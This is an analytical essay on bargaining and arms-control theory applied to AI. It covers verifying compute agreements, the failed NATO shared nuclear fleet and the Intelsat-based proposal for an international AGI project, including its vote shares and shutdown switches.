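An honest government with secrets and a cheat both have reasons to keep inspectors out. Secrets can cause a race even when nobody cheats. Suppose A and B can again race for a prize of 100, and each loses 10 by racing, but A first offers B a share. B is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. Only B knows which. A weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10 from a race, and a strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50.

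If A offers 50, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B refuses, and A expects 40 − 10 = 30 from the race that follows. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B is weak. The low offer is worth 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q to A, which is more than 50 whenever q is above one third.

At even odds, the low offer brings A 60 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of a race. If B turns out to be strong, the race wastes 20, even though both sides would have preferred any split that gave B between 50 and 70 to racing. The gamble was still worth taking given what A knew. Fearon shows that bargaining can fail in the same way when both sides agree on who would probably win, if A is unsure how much B minds the costs.

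When both sides are optimistic about winning, there may be no deal that both prefer to a race. If A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from a race, which add up to more than the prize. Fearon argues that fully rational governments could disagree like this only if each knew something the other did not. If they pooled what they knew, they would find a split that both preferred.

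A cannot find out how strong B is by asking. Suppose A promised 50 to a B that called itself strong and 10 to a B that called itself weak. A weak B would gain 40 by lying, so B would call itself strong in either case. Asking a different question does not help, because B will always give whichever answer brings the better offer. A therefore has to rely on its original estimate.

B's claim would be informative only if a weak B would not find it worth making, which here means that making it must impose a loss of more than 40 on a weak B. Fearon's examples of costly signals include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that a leader would be punished for breaking. A state could prove its strength in AI by building a more powerful system, but then it would be running the race that the deal was meant to prevent.

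B could instead let A inspect its laboratories. Suppose the visit proves that B is strong, but A also learns enough to cut B's chance of winning from 60% to 35%. A now expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a race, so it will leave B at most 45. B expects 50 if it keeps A out and races, so it refuses the inspection. A could promise B more than 45, but would have no reason to keep that promise after the visit. If the visit cut B's chance only to 45%, A would expect 45 from a race and could leave B up to 55, which makes a deal possible. In general, a deal remains possible if inspection lowers B's chance by up to 20 percentage points, because a race would leave the two sides 20 worse off in total.

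### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this tension between checking and secrecy as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking, arming itself or offering a deal. Inspection has to be thorough enough to make cheating unprofitable, but reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

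Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs B 5, has a 30% chance of success and would bring B 60 if it succeeded, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13. The deal is worth 20 to B. B loses it if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if inspectors catch a programme that has not yet succeeded. If they catch such a programme with probability t, B loses the deal with probability 0.3 + 0.7t. B no longer gains from cheating once the expected loss, 20 × (0.3 + 0.7t), reaches 13, at t = 50%. If the weapon were worth 80, inspectors would need to catch 93% of such programmes. An AI system that could bring overwhelming power would therefore require very thorough checks.

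Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible. Mistrust alone would then not prevent arms control, because inspection could compensate for it. The proof assumes that enough access would make detection certain. Mahley and Lacey denied this for biology, where an inspector can see the equipment but not what it is for. Leonard replied that the nuclear and chemical treaties also depend on purpose and that inspectors verify compliance with them reasonably well, though he agreed that biology was much harder.

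Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The infiltration also shows why assigning inspections to a neutral body may not reassure anyone.

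Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft. Limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover its shortage of supplies, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing in British protection. In the terms of the example, Britain was a weak B that did not want A to discover its weakness.

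The most instructive success is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could miss these mobile missiles, so the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. They then proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. This system would have missed some cheating, but both governments judged it good enough.

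Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings for variety. They rely heavily on what officials said about inspection, but officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can plead secrecy. Iraq meant to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so safer inspections might only have postponed the conflict. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that the trade-off caused. Soviet leaders accepted inspection partly because they concluded that their generals had exaggerated the danger, so the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion and can change faster than technology.

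### What an AI inspector would see

Katzke and Futerman apply the theory to AI. They think a treaty on AI in general is unlikely, because inspection exposes more when a technology has many other uses. They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only the development of superintelligence, which they think could work even if inspection revealed more than states would like. The arithmetic above partly supports them, because B can tolerate more exposure when the race is more damaging.

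How much an inspection would expose depends on what the inspector has to examine.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | How much computing a site did, and when | The scale and timing of the developer's projects |
| Training code | Whether the developer used forbidden methods | Methods to copy |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Whether the model came from the declared training | The model itself |
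| Test results | Whether the model has forbidden abilities | The developer's true strength, and its model's weaknesses |

Weights are the most valuable of these to a thief, but test results matter most for bargaining. A would learn from them whether B was weak or strong, and if B was weak, A would cut its offer to B from 50 to 10. Even a visit to count chips could reveal sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems and hardware vulnerabilities. If each side inspected the other's data centres, both would gain such knowledge, though one might learn more than the other.

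Engineers are trying to build the equivalent of the missile sensor, an instrument that lets inspectors answer one question and reveals nothing else. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty, since they must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, 2026). But they can at least measure something physical. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no comparable method can yet detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

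*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme for checking training in which the developer regularly saves its model's weights and records which data it used. An inspector can then repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match. The paper rates this kind of check as still needing research. Another drawback is that whoever repeats the training handles the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) moves the repetition into a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that outsiders cannot read. The enclave reports only a pass or a fail.

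Businesses already use similar technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a model in a protected environment to hide the weights from the cloud operator and the users' inputs from the model's owner. Customers have to trust the hardware, but rival states might not, since either could suspect the other of tampering with the chip. The same suspicion would apply to chips that enforced an agreement automatically.

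*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspector would receive only the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would then have to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility, which would check them without showing them to the inspector. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The operator could monitor the inspector's line through a passive optical splitter to make sure it carried only hashes.

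Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design still depends on guards or sensors to stop anyone from hiding a transmitter in the building, and on a checking facility that both sides accept. It would make the results of a forbidden computation hard to smuggle out, but would not directly stop the computation.

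The device also would not find an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared computing as a separate problem. Lacey had made the same point about undeclared laboratories. Undeclared sites should be easier to find for AI than for biology as long as the most dangerous work needs very large data centres, which are harder to hide than laboratories. Research on better algorithms is harder to monitor, and it could reduce the computing that a dangerous system needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on such research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher accepts that others may prove undesirable. For example, a review of training code could show a rival the methods that the agreement was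 meant to hold back.

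## NATO's plan for a shared nuclear fleet, 1960–1965: can control be divided?

In the early 1960s the United States offered to share nuclear missiles with its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance. These governments trusted each other far more than Truman and Stalin had, and the plan did not require anyone to inspect secret laboratories. It still failed. Its designers could divide the ships, crews and costs among several countries, but they never found a way to divide the decision to fire that satisfied everyone.

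### A fleet with several owners

The plan grew out of European doubts about American protection. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and was soon building missiles that could reach the United States. Defending Europe with nuclear weapons would now expose American cities to attack, and Europeans wondered whether any president would take that risk. Britain already had a bomb, and France tested one in 1960. West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, but American officials feared it would reverse that decision.

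The first American offer, in December 1960, was five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles, on condition that the Europeans devised a system for managing them (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*, 2004). By early 1963 the Kennedy administration preferred 25 surface ships that would look like merchant vessels and carry eight missiles each. Livingston Merchant, the ambassador who was to present the plan in Europe, told President Kennedy that the ships would cost a little over $1.8 billion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that February. Eight submarines would have been slightly cheaper, but if they were like those in the first offer, they would have carried 128 missiles, compared with 200 on the ships. European shipyards could also build the surface ships.

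The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) that NATO, or a group of its members, would own the fleet's ships and missiles. Britain and the United States would also assign some of their own bombers and submarines to NATO. These bombers and submarines would keep their national crews, and either country could take its own back if it thought its supreme interests required it. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, could not have withdrawn its share of a jointly owned ship. It was nevertheless to pay 40% of the fleet's cost, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*. Britain offered 10%, and Greece and Turkey would join only with American financial help.

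The allies tested whether sailors from several countries could run a warship together. For 18 months from June 1964, half the crew of an American destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an article on a website about the ship, describes a typical watch on the bridge, with an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. The American navy secretary, Paul Nitze, said the trial had achieved its objective. But the captain and the second-in-command were both American, so the trial did not test whether the allies could share control.

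### A right to block and a right to act

Merchant's instructions included a committee that would fire the missiles only by unanimous vote. Every member would have a veto, including the United States.

Before Merchant left, Kennedy told his advisers that the force might not attract the Europeans unless the United States gave up its veto, and that he saw no justification for doing so. He thought that giving up the veto would amount to admitting that European interests differed from American ones. The American ambassador in Paris expected the plan to collapse unless Washington yielded on control. Merchant described unanimity as "the reciprocal relinquishment of the veto by all", although a unanimity rule gives everyone a veto.

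A veto lets its holder block a launch but not order one. Europeans who doubted American protection needed a right to act, sometimes called positive control, which would let them use the missiles even if the American president refused. More vetoes could only make firing less likely. Suppose the committee has five members, and in a genuine emergency the United States would agree to fire with probability 80% and each of the other four with probability 90%, all independently. If the United States decides alone, the missiles are fired in 80% of emergencies. If all five must agree, they are fired in 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 52%.

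If any three of the five members can give the order, the missiles are launched in about 99% of emergencies, which addresses the European doubt about whether they would be used. But in about 19% of emergencies they are launched even though the United States has voted against it, and it would then risk retaliation for a decision it had opposed. The majority rule reassures the Europeans because it allows the United States to be overruled, so no change in wording could have satisfied both sides.

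| Who gives the order | Can West Germany prevent firing? | Can West Germany have missiles fired if Washington refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| The American president | No | No |
| All members of the fleet together | Yes, but only for the fleet's missiles | No |
| A majority of the members | If enough others agree | If enough others agree |
| West Germany, with its own missiles | Only for its own missiles | Yes |

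Even the right to block a launch would have covered few of NATO's nuclear weapons. The United States would still have held about 95% of them and could have fired those without asking the committee. West Germany could have blocked the launch of the fleet's 200 missiles but could not have stopped a nuclear war on its own territory. West German officials also worried that the other European members could veto the use of weapons there.

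American officials tried to resolve the disagreement by promising change later. Time's *NATO* reported a speech in which Under Secretary of State George Ball suggested that the United States would keep its veto at first and that a body representing all the members would eventually control the fleet. The West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, spoke openly of persuading the Americans to drop any special veto once the fleet existed. By December 1964, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) set out the official position that the United States might reconsider if the major European nations united under a single political authority. Any change to the charter would have needed unanimous approval, however, so the United States could have blocked the removal of its own veto.

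The Americans had to reassure the Soviet Union at the same time. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* records Kennedy telling Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, that one purpose of the fleet was to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, that the power to use the weapons would stay with the American president. Firmer assurances of this kind reduced what the fleet could offer an ally that wanted control.

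### The refusals

France had its own bomb, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted a national force that no committee could restrain. So he rejected the American plan in January 1963 and offered West Germany a part in the French force instead. Time's *NATO Nagging* reports that the French called the shared fleet a "multilateral farce" because the sharing would be an illusion while the United States controlled the missiles. De Gaulle preferred an independent force to any version of the plan that Washington was willing to offer.

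Britain also had nuclear weapons, and it had little money or manpower to spare. Its government thought a limited role in a nuclear force would make Germany want such weapons more. But it feared isolation if it stayed out, so it proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined British bombers, British and American submarines and a smaller fleet with mixed crews. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a study of Dutch cabinet records, mentions the view that this proposal was meant to kill the American one. In December 1964 the British defence minister, Denis Healey, told the Americans that the real aim was a control system that would satisfy the countries without nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's record of the talks, he called the educational value the most important point and doubted that it depended on ships with mixed crews.

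The other small allies did not much want the fleet either. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found that Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were relatively satisfied without a share in nuclear weapons, and that only West Germany was restless. The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages of joining, all political. The Dutch defence minister called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", since the West already had more nuclear weapons than it could use.

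West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted the plan in April 1963, including the rule that the United States had to consent to firing, and his successor, Ludwig Erhard, supported it more strongly. Walt Rostow, one of Kennedy's advisers, had predicted that West Germany would agree. He thought the Germans cared less about control than about "first-class citizenship" in the alliance and a lasting American commitment to Europe. So there seems to have been a bargaining range between the United States and West Germany even with the American veto. But the American government was not satisfied with a fleet belonging to those two alone and wanted Britain to join.

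The plan failed partly because of the quarrel over the veto, but opposition from outside the negotiations was also a major cause. The Soviet Union attacked the plan as a way of giving nuclear weapons to West Germany and proposed a treaty against their spread. That treaty would meet the main American aim more easily, and it gained supporters in Washington after China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. France had tolerated German participation until that month, but when an agreement began to look close, it threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the European Common Market. West German Chancellor Erhard was already under French pressure to accept a common grain price that would hurt German farmers before an election.

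Before the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, arrived in December 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide how hard to press him on the fleet. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, favoured pressing Wilson but thought the president should also hear the case against it. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, he wrote that he knew of no firm supporter of the fleet in the Senate, that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in Germany with or without it, and that the allies could consult each other more without it. He added that if Johnson went only "half steam ahead", there would be opportunities for a "gradual and ceremonial burial". On 17 December Johnson ordered his officials not to press for a binding agreement. He then leaked the order to the New York Times so that the plan's supporters on his staff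 would have to obey it.

The allies discussed the fleet into 1966, but by then they were setting up something more modest. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed a committee of defence ministers in 1965, and in December 1966 NATO established the Nuclear Planning Group, where members discussed how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The group owned no missiles and gave nobody a new right to fire them or to block their use. West Germany received a seat, and in 1968 Johnson approved further arrangements for consulting it. The group was much closer to what Healey had described than to the fleet, and NATO found it comparatively easy to run. It suited an ally that depended on American protection and wanted to be heard, but a seat in a discussion would have done much less to reassure a rival that feared the United States.

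### Splitting a prize that will not split

A decision to fire seems to be an indivisible stake. *Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) illustrates the problem with a territorial dispute. A and B both claim land worth $10 billion, made up of an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion, neither of which can be split. If they fight, A has a 65% chance of winning everything and B has a 35% chance. Fighting would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion, so A expects a net $4.5 billion from war and B expects $2.5 billion. If they divide the land, whichever side gets the river receives only $2 billion and would rather fight.

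The parties can avoid fighting by creating a company to exploit the oil. If A owns 90% of the company, and B owns 10% and takes the river, A gets 7.2 and B gets 2.8, which is better for both than fighting. Alternatively, A could keep the whole well and pay B $1 billion.

Fearon doubts that many stakes are truly indivisible, because parties can buy them, bring other issues into the bargain or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have apparently drawn lots to allocate construction contracts. When governments reject such arrangements, Fearon suspects that some other factor, often domestic politics, is responsible rather than the nature of the prize. Even the Spanish throne could have alternated between two royal houses, but no public of the time would have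 accepted this.

Slantchev adds that a leader may call something indivisible as a tactic, since a rival who believes it must either concede all of it or fight. If both leaders do this in public, neither can easily back down. British and French leaders had told their voters that no nation could be secure without its own nuclear weapons, which probably made it harder to win support for a shared fleet. Slantchev accepts that some disputes are hard to divide. In the talks to end the Korean War, the Americans wanted prisoners to choose whether to go home, while North Korea wanted all of its prisoners back. Letting half of them choose would have satisfied neither side, though one side could still have been compensated on another issue.

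Powell argues that a deal is possible even when a prize can't be divided and neither side can compensate the other for giving it up, because fighting is itself a lottery, and one that brings losses to both sides. In the race for a prize of 100 described at the beginning, A and B expected 50 and 30. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, they avoid the losses from racing and expect 60 and 40. Any draw that gives A between a 50% and a 70% chance is better for both than the race.

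Whoever loses the draw gets nothing by honouring the result, whereas B would still expect 30 from a race and A would expect 50. The loser will therefore race unless breaking the agreement brings a penalty of at least 30 for B and 50 for A, or unless its chance of winning a race has fallen to 10% or less. Powell counts indivisibility as a commitment problem for this reason. He compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is useless if the loser can go to court anyway.

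### Applying the reply to the missiles

Taking turns works for construction contracts because more contracts will follow, but a decision to fire nuclear missiles might come only once. Under a rota, whichever government had its turn that month would decide for every member. Which government that was could depend on chance, or on an enemy that waited for the most hesitant member's turn.

A lottery for permanent control would run into the commitment problem Powell describes. Suppose the United States lost the draw and West Germany later ordered a launch that the Americans thought would destroy their country. No penalty in the allies' charter could have been worse for the United States than obeying. This problem is hard to solve because enforcement usually relies on later penalties, and after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to impose them.

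Side payments worked better. The United States could not use them to end West Germany's fear of invasion, but it could offer status, information and influence over plans, which turned out to be much of what the West German government wanted. Bundy had suggested in 1963 that the fleet could also be tied to monetary and economic arrangements.

Powell's argument is most useful for explaining why the allies wanted the missiles. If the United States had been able to bind itself to defend Europe whatever the consequences, the Europeans would have had less need for the right to fire them. The fleet was supposed to make up for an American promise that they could not fully trust. Washington's veto left that promise as doubtful as before. The American troops stationed in Germany probably did more to make it believable, because they would be caught up in any invasion.

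### What can be divided in an advanced AI

Revenue from a jointly owned AI would be easy to divide, since the owners could hold shares as in the oil company. Access would be even easier to divide, because many people can use the same model at once. Owners could also take turns with computing time. Turns would come around within hours or days, so a party that was cheated could soon retaliate. But a party could use its turns to train a rival system, which would improve its outside option while the partnership lasted. An agreement would have to restrict how the parties used their computing time as well as how much they got.

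Vetoes over a joint AI system are easy to grant, because giving one party a veto does not take away another's. As in NATO, a veto's value depends on what else the other party owns, so it gives little protection from a partner that has a better system of its own.

The value of a veto also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Not firing was the safe outcome for an American government afraid of being dragged into a war, but it might have been a disaster for a West German government facing invasion. With AI, a veto over releasing a new model is reassuring if the world is safe without that model, but a veto over switching off a system that has begun to misbehave would be dangerous. The owners could therefore require everyone's consent to start a system and allow any one of them to stop it. Each could then act alone only in the direction they all considered safe. However, an owner could threaten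 to stop the system whenever it wanted a concession, and stopping would not be safe if an outsider was close to building its own. Weighted voting would reduce the power of a single objector, but an owner could then be outvoted on something it regarded as a matter of survival.

The final decision to deploy is harder to share. At first the owners can divide it into stages, starting with a few users and tasks and reversing any step that goes badly. Eventually they may reach a step they cannot reverse, such as publishing the weights or putting the system in charge of weapons. An owner who is overruled on that step cannot undo it, just as the United States could not have undone a nuclear launch it had voted against.

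A jointly owned AI system can serve some of its owners' different goals at once. If one owner wants medical research and another wants energy research, the system can do both, although owners with different beliefs about the future may disagree about how to pursue even a shared aim. But it cannot help one owner seize an island while helping another keep it. The owners could forbid the system to take part in such disputes, but that would be another right to block its use, and each owner might then build a second system for those disputes.

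A lasting military lead is the hardest part to divide, because if two states share it equally, neither is ahead. Both might accept that if each mainly wanted to prevent the other from getting ahead. If one is to lead, it would have to compensate the other, and the two would be tempted to cheat at different times. The other state can still race until the leader's system is finished, after which the leader may be strong enough to stop paying. Paying everything in advance would remove the risk of missed payments but increase the risk of a race, because the other state could spend the money on its own system.

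## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AI

In August 1964, while NATO members were still arguing about their nuclear fleet, many of the same governments founded Intelsat to own a satellite network together. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months later and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a similar organisation to build AGI. Its shares and votes would work much as Intelsat's did, but its members might lack the reasons Intelsat's members had to trust each other's promises.

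### A temporary deal among a few countries

The United States could have built the network alone, but its government committed to sharing it before consulting any other country, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. The Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites, and a network that reached poor countries would give it a quick victory and win friends there. The government also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which planned its own network. That network would have needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Domestic rivalry, often an obstacle to joint control, encouraged it in this case.

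Congress set up a company, Comsat, in 1962 to create the satellite system with other countries, and the negotiations took only two years. American officials kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poor countries to demand one vote each. Their main counterpart was Western Europe, whose governments bargained as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

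The terms appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a share of an estimated $200 million and held a matching share of the votes. The negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic but also counted long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States. It received 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

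Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, which the United States held alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, so the United States had to find 12.5 points among the other members' 39. The Europeans held 30.5 of those and could block a decision if they voted together, because Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them. But for some of the more urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if they were still unresolved after sixty days. The Europeans could therefore delay the Americans on these matters, but could not stop them without help from at least one of the other three.

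New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share, initially 61%, could therefore not fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough. Slotten (2015) points out in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that they could have stayed out and leased channels as customers. But joining gave them a share of the revenue, free use of the inventions that came out of the work, a chance to win contracts and some influence. Slotten adds that weighted voting suited Western Europe better than it suited most of the world, and that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model. Joining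 also required little commitment, since any member could leave on three months' notice.

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. The treaty required the United States to convene a conference on permanent terms in 1969. The agreements that followed took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. They also required Comsat to hand over management of the system by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up regional networks.

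The promise to renegotiate was believable because the United States made it at the height of its technological lead, when all the parties expected the Europeans to be in a stronger position by the time of the renegotiation. In the Baruch Plan example of a commitment problem, by contrast, the side that is getting stronger promises concessions that nobody will be able to enforce later. The United States also needed its partners in the meantime. A satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. If the United States had left Intelsat, its satellites could have carried calls to few other countries.

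### The Soviet rival

The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) lists three Soviet objections. First, the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes. Second, the treaty's aim of a single global system seemed hostile to the Soviet Union's own Molniya satellites. Third, only members of the International Telecommunication Union could join, which kept out communist China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

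The Soviet government proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1967 and signed the agreement with its allies in 1971. Every member had one vote, but the CIA expected the Soviet Union to make the important decisions because no other member had the satellites or the rockets to launch them. By May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members and was testing a prototype, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites.

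The refusal made little difference to either side. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so the Soviet Union had little need for a worldwide network, and it could buy Intelsat's services when it wanted them. It agreed to build an Intelsat ground station for the emergency link between Moscow and Washington. It showed interest in joining in 1985, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat*, but was still only a customer at the end of the decade. Intelsat could ignore a rival network because a second set of satellites threatened nobody. An organisation building AGI to avoid a dangerous race would find a rival project harder to ignore.

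### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill sets out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He offers it tentatively and does not intend to continue the work. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He expects the project to then build superintelligence.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chip manufacturing, to make it easier for China to join.

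Members would stop training their own most advanced models. Under the draft treaty, they would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. With a large enough lead, it could slow down at dangerous moments. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

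Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project. Under its proposal, the United States would decide everything else and own 52% of the shares. The other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train their own advanced models. Countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would have no votes.

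### Working out the votes

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7% to reach two thirds. The other founders would hold 15%, so if they all agreed with the United States, the group would have 67% and could outvote everyone else. But the average ally among them would own 1.9%, so if even one of that size dissented, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

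The result changes if some shares carry no votes and the rest are scaled up to 100%.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 14.7% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 52/77 = 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 52/67 = 77.6% | None |

The second row would apply if companies bought the whole 23%, or at the start, before anyone had bought any of it. The third row would apply if countries in good standing also received profits but no votes. The draft treaty suggests this, because it lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of full membership. In both cases the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself, and only the need for six founders would restrain it.

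However, the draft treaty omits that second requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. If the treaty took effect as drafted and companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States could choose the AI's goals, release its weights and amend the treaty without the consent of any ally. This is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but it would defeat the purpose of the plan. Restoring the founders' vote would fix it, as would Intelsat's old rule, which required support beyond the largest member's own vote and so gave the other members a say however large that vote became.

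### What each party would gain

Sharing costs may not save the United States money. If the organisation pays for a training run three times larger than an American project would have attempted, the 52% American share is 1.56 times what the smaller run would have cost. In return for the extra spending, the United States would get a longer lead. It would also get first claim on chips and manufacturing equipment, as well as researchers who might refuse to work for an all-American project.

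The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, stop their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets, or build a system of their own. MacAskill admits that many of these moves are very unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, because countries without a share in it might fear losing all their power. But American leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would also have more reason to keep the technology to themselves.

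Allies would join because the alternative might be an American AGI over which they had no influence. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that large benefits make agreement easier, since even a small fraction like the allies' 15% could be worth an enormous amount. This is persuasive for money and medicine but less so for security, because a country's safety depends on its power relative to others.

American companies would have to give up more than AT&T did. The American government controlled all the country's rockets in the 1960s and had developed much of the satellite technology. But private companies own almost all the chips that the AI project would need, and they may prefer running their own projects to becoming contractors. MacAskill would let them buy shares, partly to make the plan more acceptable.

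### Keeping the United States to its word

MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. For Intelsat, the delay favoured the weaker members, whose technology was catching up. An AI project would probably renegotiate after the United States had gained its greatest advantage. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance grows with time, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. The allies would also have less reason to believe such a promise. Their main bargaining strength is the supply of chips and equipment, and they cannot withhold what they have already delivered.

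MacAskill wants leaders in all the founding countries to have access to switches that can shut down the data centres, to prevent the United States from taking them over once it has AGI. Suppose the system is worth 100 and the United States gets 52 by honouring the deal. If it seizes the system, it gets nothing if the switches work and 100 if they fail, so seizure is worthwhile only if the switches have less than a 48% chance of working. If sole control is worth 1,000, because it would let the United States dictate terms to every other country, the switches need about a 95% chance of working to deter a seizure.

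A switch also deters a seizure only if its holder would use it. If the United States seized the system, it could offer to keep paying each ally its old share of the profits. An ally that mostly wanted the money would accept, since it would get nothing if the system were shut down. An ally that feared American domination might refuse, and if any founder could use the switch alone, the United States would have to satisfy all eight.

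Requiring six founders to act together would stop any one of them from holding the project to ransom, but the United States would then need to win over only three allies to disable the switches. MacAskill suspects that the United States might not tolerate such switches in any form. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would be easier to accept, but the other founders could not destroy the chips owned by the United States.

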